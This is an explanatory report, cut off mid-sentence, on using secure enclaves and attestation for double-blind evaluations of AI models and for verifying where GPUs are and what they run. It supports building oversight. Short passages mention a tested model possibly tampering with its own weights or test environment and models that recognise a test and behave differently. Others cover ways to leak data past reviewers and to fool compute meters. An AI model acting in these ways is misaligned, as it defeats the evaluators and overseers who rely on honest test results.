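
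Replacing the two balances with a model and a list of questions gives a double-blind evaluation. The millionaires' program is a few lines long and anyone can read it, but the program for a model test is much longer, and each side may want to keep parts of it secret too.

### How PySyft handles approval

The first trial used PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017 that builds tools for studying data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists enclaves and purely cryptographic methods among the technologies that OpenMined combines for this purpose. All of them rely on a procedure for getting permission, which is older than OpenMined's work with GPUs. In *Syft 0.5* (2021), the owner of a dataset approved or refused each request, by hand or through an automatic policy.

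An organisation puts its private data on its own server, which PySyft calls a Datasite, along with a mock version that has the same format but invented contents. An outside researcher can see only the mock. The researcher writes a Python function that works on the mock and then asks the owner to run it on the real data, as OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* shows.

*Part 4* of OpenMined's tutorial follows such a request. Rachel, a researcher, wants to train a classifier on a cancer centre's data, and Owen reviews her code for the centre. He compares the code with her project description, then runs it on the mock data. He gets the same accuracy as Rachel, 59 percent on the held-out cases, so the code behaves the same way on his machine. He then runs it on the real data, gets 97 percent, and approves the release. The tutorial warns owners to look out for malicious code, but Owen has to recognise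 it himself.

Policies attached to the request limit what his approval allows. According to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, an input policy ties the function to one named dataset, so Rachel can't reuse an approved function on another file. An output policy limits how often she can run it, usually to once. An owner can write stricter policies, such as one that releases only averages, but PySyft doesn't include these by default. A function that returned the whole private table would comply with both standard policies, and only someone reading the code carefully would stop it.

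Neither owner in a double-blind test can do as Owen did and try the code on the real data before approving it. The real model and the real questions come together only after both owners approve, so each must decide from the code and the mocks.

### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, OpenMined tried a joint test in an enclave with staff from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. To their knowledge, it was the first practical test of an H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

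Anthropic and AISI each set up a Datasite on a small cluster of ordinary servers. OpenMined's software also ran in a confidential container in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an H100 and an AMD processor protected by SEV-SNP. All three systems had to communicate directly, so both organisations had to approve the connection and change their firewall rules to admit specific outside traffic.

All the assets were stand-ins. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took the place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology problems, took the place of AISI's confidential questions. Each stand-in also had a mock version so that the participants could rehearse the whole procedure.

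To propose a test, a researcher at either organisation studied the mocks, wrote the evaluation code in Python, with any outside packages it needed, and submitted it with policies on the inputs, the outputs and the conditions of the run. Reviewers at Anthropic and AISI then read the code and the policies independently.

The reviewers could also check the enclave's attestation, which covered every layer from the firmware up to the application. Microsoft and NVIDIA supplied the verifiers. Trask and colleagues argue that trust in these two companies is not strictly necessary because anyone could run a verifier, although users would then have to trust whoever ran it. For the GPU, this would do little to reduce reliance on NVIDIA, since any verifier still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

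Once satisfied, each side signed all the code that the enclave was to run, without having seen the other side's asset. A shared log let both sides review every action in the project. The signatures mattered because the initial measurement did not cover evaluation code that arrived after launch. The measurement could show that the machine was running PySyft, which was supposed to refuse unapproved code. Each organisation therefore had to trust both the chips and PySyft's freedom from serious bugs.

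After the approvals, the researcher started the run. The two Datasites sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave computed the answers, and only the researcher received them. It then deleted the remaining data and shut down. Both sides had approved the deletion software, so neither had to rely on the other's promise to delete the data.

### What the 28 minutes measured

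The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the test together, approve it and get the result. For 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total, they were waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. The rest of the time they were reading, discussing and approving.

Trask and colleagues present this as a baseline for procedure, not for computing. They assumed that enclaves can attest to their software and asked whether two organisations could agree on a computation over assets they would not show each other. They attribute the 71 seconds to immature code that ordinary engineering could speed up. This seems right, since answering five questions with GPT-2 is very little work for an H100.

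For the same reason, the 4 percent isn't a guide to how the time would divide in a real test. Thousands of long prompts to a large model could keep GPUs busy for hours, but reviewing the code would take no longer for five thousand questions than for five. *Double Blind Evals* nevertheless cites the pilot when it argues that the main bottleneck has shifted from the enclave's computational overhead to legal agreements and code review. The pilot is decent evidence that review is slow, but it put too little load on the GPU to be evidence about the overhead.

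The same caution applies to the pilot report's statement that GPU enclaves reduce performance by less than 5 percent. That figure comes from *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2024), who tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than GPT-2. Trask and colleagues report no run with the protection switched off, so the pilot has no overhead figure of its own.

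The 28 minutes also exclude preparation. Trask and colleagues list "bureaucratic burden" among their criteria and define it as the time each party needed to collect approvals for the pilot, but they report a time only for the call. Setting up a cluster, changing a firewall at an AI company and getting a security team's consent could easily take weeks, especially when the assets are secret.

Participants in the pilot said the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of earlier work at OpenMined, reports a similar finding from interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, researchers, policy advisers and nonprofits. Even when the enclave worked as intended, people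 had trouble interpreting its guarantees and agreeing on who could decide what. The account is from a personal portfolio, so it counts for less than a published study.

The obstacle grows when a test changes, because an approval covers only the code that the reviewers read, and evaluators often revise their code after seeing the first answers. If each revision took everyone another 27 minutes, ten revisions would take four and a half hours. A test that depends on follow-up questions would need either quicker reviews or broader approvals, which protect less.

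### Hiding the code as well

The researcher in the pilot could see GPT-2's whole architecture, meaning how its layers are built and connected. This did no harm because that architecture is public. A developer would be unlikely to show an outsider the architecture of a secret model, and Trask and colleagues listed protecting it as future work.

*Double Blind Evals* describes PySyft's newer procedure, which lets either party black out parts of its code. It works because any program consists of smaller functions, and the smallest, such as adding two tables of numbers, are public and give nothing away. The parties agree on a list of these elementary functions that cannot send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions on the list. The evaluator can't read the developer's blacked-out code but knows that it can't send the questions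 out of the enclave, and the developer gets the same assurance about the evaluator's code.

The result of the test still has to leave the enclave, and hidden evaluation code could encode pieces of the weights in it. A reviewer who can't read the code wouldn't notice. The size of the result limits how much can leak. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about ten bits of information, whereas even GPT-2's weights take up hundreds of megabytes. But every extra run can leak another ten bits, which is one reason to approve code for a single use.

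Full answers contain far more information than a score, and evaluators often need to read them. If the developer also received them, it could probably guess many of the questions. It is therefore as important to control who receives the output as who approves the code.

### An audit for people outside the room

In the pilot, only the two organisations had to believe the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge, describes a test designed to let ordinary chatbot users confirm that the model behind the chatbot had passed a particular audit.

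Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a technology from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that gives an isolated virtual machine its own share of a rented server's processor cores and memory. The prototype runs only on CPUs. They chose Nitro Enclaves because they reasoned that a design that works there should also work on more capable hardware.

The auditor first agrees on the audit code and the questions with a regulator. The developer sees neither. The protocol then has up to three stages:

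1. Preparation, which is optional. An enclave makes a smaller copy of the developer's model by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. Audit. The developer sends the model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the code and the questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the code can't interfere with other software. It then publishes one overall result, with an attestation, in a public log.
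3. Use. An enclave that serves customers fetches the attestations from the log and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash differs from the one in the log, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise it sends each answer with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

As in AIGovTool, the file owners check the enclave's attestation before agreeing on an encryption key with it, so Amazon's staff and the other party see only ciphertext.

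The last stage would show that customers get the same model that the auditor tested, which a signed score alone can't do. A user who received a harmful answer could then prove to a regulator which audited model had produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could likewise prove in court, after an accident, that the model in control had passed its audit. Their measurements cover the benchmark runs but not the service to customers.

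Unlike in PySyft, nobody at the developer reads the audit code, so the developer relies on the sandbox, the regulator's judgement and the small size of the single result to protect the weights. A developer that distrusts the regulator as well as the auditor would probably find this harder to accept than PySyft's joint review.

The published protocol is also incomplete. Schnabl and colleagues say they left out defences against the reuse of old messages, which a real system would need. In the text, the audit's attestation covers the model, the audit and the result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing step, probably by oversight. An implementation that copied the pseudocode exactly would leave the result unsigned, so anyone could replace it.

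### What the CPU version cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues took 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to trick a model into harmful answers). They also ran the tests on two ordinary CPU servers and on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-center GPU, which ran the model at 16 bits per weight.

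| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 CPU cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary server, 8 CPU cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| L40S GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 10 percent slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores, but it cost about twice as much per token (a piece of text about four characters long in English). The cost was higher because a Nitro enclave takes its cores and memory from a larger server, and the customer has to rent the whole machine.

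Running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU raised the cost far more than running it in an enclave did. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the L40S GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. But the 21.7 figure matches a comparison of the GPU with the ordinary four-core server, not with the enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU.

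A short multiple-choice test might still cost only a few dollars to run, which is negligible for a regulator. But at under two tokens per second, long tests would be impractical on any budget, especially those in which a model works through a task over many steps.

Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on GPUs with confidential-computing mode would "likely" have an overhead as small as five times, but they did not build one and give no calculation for the estimate. The estimate is much higher than the few percent that Zhu and colleagues measured for the H100's protected mode, so it is best read as a cautious guess about a whole system.

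The quantised copy is a bigger problem for an auditor than the price. It scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the model on the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. If a developer serves the full model to customers and has only the copy audited, the attestation from the preparation stage proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In a test of dangerous abilities, a weakened copy would tend to make the original look safer than it is. The toxicity results are little help either way, because the enclave's 2.4 percent and the GPU's 2.6 percent amount to 12 and 13 answers out of 500.

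Amazon also has two roles in this set-up, because it both rents out the server and vouches for the Nitro enclave. *Double Blind Evals* argues that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer are unlikely to collude, which is harder to assume when one company fills both roles. The 2024 pilot separated the roles somewhat better, since AMD and NVIDIA made the chips and Microsoft ran the cloud, although Microsoft also ran one of the verifiers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But every enclave would then hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

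### What the two trials left untested

The pilot showed that staff at two organisations could approve a computation together and run it on an H100 in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* showed that an enclave could run standard benchmarks on a small but usable language model and tie the score to hashes of the model and the test. Neither trial did both. The pilot used five questions, and in *Attestable Audits* the Cambridge researchers used 1,500 prompts but played every role themselves.

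Both trials also used only public models and public questions, so a failure of the protection would have exposed no secrets. In August 2026, OpenMined announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model, one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. There, OpenMined credits its 2024 pilot with useful feedback on security and usability, but says the pilot "did not accomplish the central milestone" of two organisations protecting their actual confidential assets with an enclave. Because the pilot used GPT-2, Anthropic's security staff never had to decide whether they trusted the enclave with a model worth stealing.

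Neither trial included an attempt to cheat, such as submitting code that tried to smuggle out weights or questions. The pilot's reviewers knew the code was harmless, so their 27-minute review provides little evidence of whether they would have caught a well-hidden leak, or how long a search for one would have taken.

Both trials also used fixed lists of prompts. Some evaluators need to look inside a model, for instance at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Activations reveal much more about a model than a score does, and neither trial tested a rule for how much of this internal data a developer should release.

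Both models fitted on one machine, but a frontier model needs many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues noted that, at the time, confidential GPU computing did not support more than one. Trask and colleagues warn that in a cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a secret model is built, even if nobody can read the messages.

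## Has an outside evaluator tested a proprietary model this way?

Two outside evaluators have tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. Google DeepMind developed the model, and Google keeps its weights secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the tests on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Both evaluators used questions that Google was not supposed to see, whereas the 2024 trial used public assets in place of the secrets.

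Miles Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is closer to a think tank than an auditor. It wants outside audits of advanced AI to become possible and planned a few pilot audits to get the practice started. OpenMined provided PySyft for both tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, provided AVERI's questions.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how a chatbot responds to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. AVERI used a reserve that no model had processed, with prompts on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote the prompts had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. Even the MLCommons working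 groups that defined the hazards, which included people from AVERI, did not generally see the prompts. Singapore's institute brought its own private set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Most of what follows relies on a paper by Trask and colleagues, which describes AVERI's test in far more detail than Singapore's. All 30 authors took part or work for an organisation that did. Half of them, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation, and the rest come from OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. They are still frank about several weaknesses.

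They call the tests the first of their kind for a "frontier-class" proprietary model and a closed benchmark. MLCommons and Google had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave in Google's cloud, so what's new is the kind of model. "Frontier-class" is also generous, because the model ran on one GPU and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 22, 2025, thirteen months before the announcement.

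### AVERI's test, step by step

The test ran on a server in Google's cloud with an Intel TDX processor and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The server used Confidential Space, Google's service for running an agreed program inside a confidential virtual machine. Trask and colleagues describe both a general procedure and the particular set-up for AVERI. Taken together, they imply roughly this sequence:

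1. The server starts and records its measurements in the attestation report. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the report.
2. Google's attestation service checks the evidence and signs the result, and NVIDIA's attestation software handles the evidence from the H100.
3. Google streams the model's uncompressed weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection, with the verification keys and security settings that its software needs.
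4. Each side uploads its code through PySyft, reviews the other's and approves the run.
5. AVERI encrypts its prompts and sends them to the enclave.
6. Google's Model Server, the program that runs Gemini, answers the prompts. It exchanges data with the other software through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine that needs no network.
7. AVERI receives the encrypted answers and decrypts them, and its staff grade them.

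Without the key pair in step 1, a dishonest operator could show AVERI a valid report from one enclave and then connect AVERI to a different machine. The report contains the public key, so AVERI knows that only the enclave that produced the report can read what AVERI sends.

In the general procedure, only overall scores leave the enclave. But AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's outputs, so the answers must have left too. This posed little risk to Google, since any paying customer can get answers from Gemini. AVERI's main concern was that Google not see the answers. OpenMined states that DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

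Grading outside the enclave was also a departure from AILuminate's usual method. MLCommons grades official tests with a group of AI models that it has tuned for the purpose. Running those models in the enclave would have required more memory and given Google more outside code to review. Staff grading avoided both problems, but having people read every answer would get expensive with thousands of prompts.

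### What AVERI could inspect

Trask and colleagues' ideal is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. An evaluator could then compile the code itself or ask somebody it trusts to do so. One honest person who got a different hash would be enough to expose a substitution.

AVERI's test fell short of this ideal in several places.

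| Part of the system | Supplier | What AVERI could check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's microcode and security firmware | Intel | The code is closed, but the report states its version |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | The code is closed, but the H100 attests to it |
| Operating system in the enclave | Google | The code is open and Google publishes reference values, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds |
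| PySyft | OpenMined | The code is open |
| Software that runs Gemini | Google | Some of the code is closed |
| Service that signs and verifies the attestation | Google | AVERI had to trust the result |

Outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system because Google's build process uses private signing keys as an input. An external party has validated that process, which gives some reassurance, but AVERI could not compile the code and compare hashes.

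The closed code for running Gemini is a bigger gap. PySyft's newer procedure lets a developer black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data over a network. To use this procedure, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely on functions from open-source libraries. The team judged that this was too much engineering for the project, so the enclave included some Google code that AVERI couldn't read and the tool couldn't check. AVERI knowingly accepted this.

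Trask and colleagues also have to trust closed code from Intel, but they reasonably worry little about it because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud provider can't give one customer a version that spies on them. Google, however, wrote its own closed code and could have changed it for this test alone. A change would have produced a different hash, but AVERI had no independent way to know which hash to expect.

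### What "neither side could see" depends on

In DeepMind's announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights and that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The evidence for the first claim is quite different from the evidence for the second.

Google took little risk with the weights, which never left its own cloud. AVERI sent prompts and received text, and the PySyft procedure let Google review any code AVERI wanted to run beside the model. A developer without a cloud business would have to put its weights on another company's servers or let the evaluator choose the servers. That would be a much harder decision for a security team, and the Gemini tests did not require it.

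The prompts were at greater risk because they had to be readable inside a machine that Google owned. Google was both the cloud provider and the developer whose conduct the test was meant to guard against, so the argument that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude offers little reassurance.

Google could have obtained the prompts without any help from Intel or NVIDIA. Its closed code could have copied them out of the enclave if nothing else on the machine blocked the connection. It could have built a modified operating system and published matching reference values, though the external validation makes this less likely. Its attestation service could also have reported that a machine was in the expected state when it was not. The paper's general discussion warns that closed code a user has no reason to trust might copy the user's data out of an enclave.

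There is no sign that Google did any of this. Risking it for a set of test questions would have been strange, since other customers rely on the same cloud service to keep their data private. But that argument rests on Google's incentives, and it would also apply to a contract that forbids Google to keep the prompts. The enclave adds most protection against accidents, such as questions ending up in a log and later in training data. It keeps the questions off Google's ordinary servers, unless the closed code contains a forgotten logging routine that can reach the network.

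Two of the remedies look fairly straightforward. A verifier outside Google, such as Intel's attestation service, could check the processor's evidence, and Google could take the signing keys out of the build process so that outsiders could reproduce the operating system. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions would be harder, but it would matter most, because the other two changes would still leave code that nobody outside Google can read. Trask and colleagues say they will return to these problems in future work.

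They also speculate that attestation could help in testing very capable models, for example for hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or its test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This seems too optimistic, because the procedure they describe measures each layer only as it loads. To catch tampering during the test, a trusted component would have to keep measuring the software and stop the machine if it changed.

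### The missing numbers

Trask and colleagues report no score for Gemini in either test, and they don't give the number of prompts, the running time or the cost, or mention any failed runs. The announcement by Isaac and colleagues also omits these details and refers readers to a technical report. OpenMined points to further accounts by AVERI and MLCommons.

MLCommons' rules may explain the lack of a score in AVERI's case. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from all or part of AILuminate unless MLCommons has issued them as official results. A pilot that used some of the reserve prompts and staff graders would presumably count as unofficial. These rules would not explain the missing Singapore score, because those prompts were not from AILuminate.

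The paper's figure of less than 5 percent speed overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post. Trask and colleagues did not measure the overhead in their own test. They say the work needed a high level of coordination between people, but without times for the steps, it is hard to tell how much had improved since the 2024 trial.

The missing scores also leave it unclear whether Gemini behaved the same in the enclave as in Google's ordinary service. A simple experiment would have been to run a few hundred public prompts through both and compare the answers, but Trask and colleagues report no such comparison. Close agreement would have been evidence that the enclave had not changed the model's behaviour and that the model inside it was the one Google sells. The enclave's evidence can show that a particular file was loaded, but only Google knew which file it should be.

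### What secret questions add to a score

Isaac and colleagues compare a contaminated benchmark to an exam that a student has seen in advance. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that contamination raises scores, and that the effect grows with model size and the amount of leaked material. If that holds for the largest models, a leaked test would raise their scores the most, so evaluators have more reason to protect the questions as models grow.

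No model had processed AVERI's prompts before, so they could not have leaked through an earlier test. If the enclave worked as intended, AVERI could reuse them on next year's model and attribute a change in the score to the model. Reuse is probably the method's most useful feature, although every further run would expose the prompts to Google's closed code again.

A developer can prepare for the type of question even when the test prompts are secret. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts, and a company could train its model to refuse requests like them, which would also raise its score on the secret prompts. Whether this is cheating is debatable, since a safety benchmark exists partly to encourage such refusals. But a good score would then be weaker evidence of how the model handles harmful requests that are very different from the practice prompts.

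A developer could also test many versions and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one company tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, before it published the top score. Secret questions alone would not prevent this, but the approval procedure might, because the evaluator has to agree to every run and so can count them. The evaluator would still need the right to publish that count.

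The term "double-blind" comes from medicine, where neither the patients nor their assessors know who got the real treatment. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff had to judge whether each answer was harmful, and they presumably knew which model wrote it. Someone who expected Gemini to do well could have been more lenient without noticing. Mixing in answers from other models, with the names removed, would be an easy precaution.

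Google could not contest a grade, because it saw neither the question nor the answer. If a grader misread a harmless answer as a dangerous one, Google would learn only that its score had dropped. In AVERI's case, MLCommons could act as a referee, since it owns the prompts and did not develop the model. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, so there was no obvious referee outside the institute.

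Even a perfectly run test has the ordinary limits of a benchmark, and running it in an enclave does not remove them. MLCommons warns on one of its results pages that a good AILuminate result does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so the prompts differ from what real users ask, and scores vary with the choice of prompts.

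### Looking inside a model

AVERI could read only Gemini's outputs. Some safety tests also need the model's activations, which an evaluator might check for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to activations because it usually means giving them the weights.

In June 2026, Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, and Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, reported a trial of such a test. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, tell the story from Tinfoil's side. The design came from Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain. The two sides bring the same assets as in the Gemini tests, but the auditor gets four further kinds of access:

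- activation capture, which copies out the activations;
- representation steering, which changes the activations during a run to see how the model's behaviour shifts;
- expert-routing analysis, for models that use only some of their parts, called experts, on each piece of text, which records the parts that were active;
- input gradients, which measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output.

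The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters from a family with publicly available weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The researchers captured its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the UK AI Safety Institute). The model was far larger than those in the earlier enclave tests, but it again stood in for a proprietary model. McCann-Sayles and Verma name no developer that put secret weights into the system.

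They write that attestation gives both sides proof of exactly what ran and lets auditors know that they are testing the correct weights. They don't list which files and programs the trial's attestation covered. With a public model, the weights are easy to check because anyone can hash the published files and compare. With a secret model, the check would depend on a hash the developer had committed to beforehand.

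The trial did measure speed. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally records the instructions needed to produce a token and replays them on the GPU with a single command. To copy out activations, vllm-lens has to run its own code between the model's layers, and a replayed recording would skip that code. vllm-lens therefore turns recording off, and the CPU has to send the instructions one at a time. In confidential-computing mode, traffic between the CPU and the GPU is encrypted, so sending hundreds of separate instructions per token incurs the encryption overhead far more often.

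| How the model ran | Protection off | Protection on | Added by protection | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| One at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds seem to come from a different model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name. They give the overhead for GLM-5.1 as 33 to 38 percent in the text, but in their table only the lower figure is for that model. Either way, most of the overhead comes from running one instruction at a time, which added 33.1 percent even without vllm-lens.

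The table also shows that an auditor who wants activations would face most of the slowdown even on an ordinary server. With protection off, giving up the recorded instructions made the run about 3.5 times as long, and protection then added roughly another third. As a partial fix, McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest giving up the recording only for the layers that the auditor wants to examine, but nobody had built this at the time. For an audit that runs once, a slowdown of this size is probably acceptable anyway.

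Deciding what the auditor may take away is harder. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can consider even the size of the weights or serving code highly sensitive. The length of one activation vector reveals the model's width, and a record of expert routing reveals at least part of how the model is divided into experts. Activations also take up a lot of space. If a model passes 6,000 numbers between layers for each token, at 16 bits each, the activations for one token at one layer take up 12 kilobytes, about ten thousand times as much as a test score.

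Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The strictest version would keep the activations inside, run the auditor's analysis there and release only the conclusion. This works when the auditor knows in advance what to look for. But much research on model internals is exploratory, so needing new approval for every code change would be a bigger burden than in a test with fixed questions.

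## Can attestation show an overseer where GPUs are and what they are running?

A GPU's attestation report doesn't include its location or workload, so an H100 in Shenzhen would return the same measurements as one in Rotterdam. To locate a GPU, an overseer needs evidence that depends on where it is, such as the time a message takes to reach the chip or an inspector's visit to the building. To learn what the GPU is running, the overseer needs a measurement of the software above the firmware or an external sign of the work, such as power use.

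### Lucid Computing's two servers

Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology for AI chips, plans to collect both kinds of evidence on working machines. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site inside a government-funded research institute, whose cluster runs live jobs for domestic users. The first version adds equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims:

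- where the computing happens, based on an identity that hardware gives the server;
- how the operator uses the GPUs, based on a declaration of each job that a machine checks against telemetry (readings of power use and network traffic);
- which model the server has loaded, based on attestation by the CPU's and GPUs' enclaves.

Lucid presented this as an 18-month plan and appears to have published no results so far, so the system's stated performance is still a target.

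The evidence comes from several devices:

1. When the server powers on, a boot controller starts before the main processor. It checks the firmware of the other components, anchors the server's identity and signs readings of its power use. Lucid is building the controller on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.
2. The enclaves attest to the software that runs the job and to the model it has loaded.
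3. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict what goes in and out. They also randomise the routing of inference requests, presumably so that the operator can't steer certain requests to a chosen server. The card commits to statistics about the traffic, for instance by publishing their hash, and no device keeps a full copy of the traffic.
4. A separate machine in the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares these signals with the job manifest, a signed declaration of what the job is. It then applies the agreed policy and issues a receipt.

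The receipts form a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it, as in the registers of a TPM. Changing a receipt would change every later hash, so an overseer who holds the latest hash would notice. An operator could still delete the last few receipts if nobody outside had seen them, so the overseer should collect the latest hash often. The chain also doesn't reveal whether a receipt was false when it was written.

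### What the hardware signs and what the overseer infers

An overseer might want to confirm that "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period", one of Lucid's examples. The devices in the design can sign only narrower facts, so someone has to infer the claim from those facts.

| Claim | What the hardware attests or records | What the overseer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | which server this is | that the server is still in the stated building |
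| How the operator uses the GPUs | power readings and traffic statistics | how many operations the GPUs performed, and for what kind of job |
| Which model the server has loaded | the runtime software and the loaded model | that the measurement belongs to the model the overseer has in mind |

The controller identifies the server, and an audit links that identity to a location. But a technician could remove the GPUs and leave the controller behind. Each H100 has its own certificate, so the overseer would have to request reports from all eight to notice that any were missing.

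The link from power to operations is looser. An estimator would multiply energy use by a typical number of operations per joule, which Lucid intends to calibrate with H100 benchmarks. That number varies because a GPU that is waiting for data still draws power. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) reviews the published ideas for such sensors and lists several difficulties, including this one and the risk that an operator fakes the physical signal. Ruiloba Portilla judges the sensors best suited to catching large violations.

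Lucid's target is an error of at most 10 percent against the H100 benchmarks. Whether that is enough depends on the cluster's size. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs each perform 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^23 per day in total. An operator who consistently hid 10 percent of this work would accumulate 10^24 hidden operations in under twelve days. Random errors would mostly cancel out over that time, so the danger is a steady bias that the operator has learned to exploit. Benchmarks wouldn't reveal such a bias, because they aren't designed to deceive the meter.

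Confidential-computing mode disables the GPU's own performance counters, but power readings remain available because the boot controller takes them from outside the chip. According to Ruiloba Portilla, however, power patterns may distinguish training from inference but can't distinguish one kind of training from another. Lucid hopes to add recomputation, in which a trusted machine repeats a sample of the declared work and compares the results. That would provide stronger evidence about the sampled jobs than power readings do.

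### An attack plan that the builder does not see

The host institute's team controls the security testing and writes the test plan, which Lucid Computing does not review in advance. The team will try to swap the memory chip that stores firmware, break in through debugging ports, forge attestations, fake power readings and send data over hidden network routes. It will also flood the system with traffic, look for side channels (indirect signals, such as timing, that reveal secrets) and tamper with the hardware.

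Besides the power estimate, Lucid has set three acceptance targets: the system should detect an unauthorised move of the GPUs, it should detect any traffic above the approved limits, and Lucid should repair every vulnerability that the testers rate as High or Critical. The location target has no distance or deadline, so an alarm a week after a move would seem to meet it as well as an alarm within a minute, though the delay would matter to anyone tracking smuggled chips.

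Before testing starts, Lucid and the institute are to agree on a protocol that requires them to publish the results, including any failures. The tests address a weakness of the earlier work, since neither the 2024 pilot nor *Attestable Audits* included an attempt to cheat. A published failure would probably be more useful to other designers than another successful demonstration. However, the institute hosts the equipment it will attack, so it is not a complete outsider, and it lacks the motives of a developer trying to hide a training run.

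Lucid calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that scaling it from two servers to a hundred thousand GPUs is an unsolved problem. It considers the hardest part to be the number of added devices and the need to ensure that each one is installed correctly. The design also can't cover GPUs that are undeclared or lack the equipment.

### Estimating distance from delay

Lucid's first design relies on an audit to tie a server to a place. A checker can also estimate distance by timing a message. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a GPU a nonce and gets a signed answer after t milliseconds, and the chip needed s of them to prepare it, the GPU is at most

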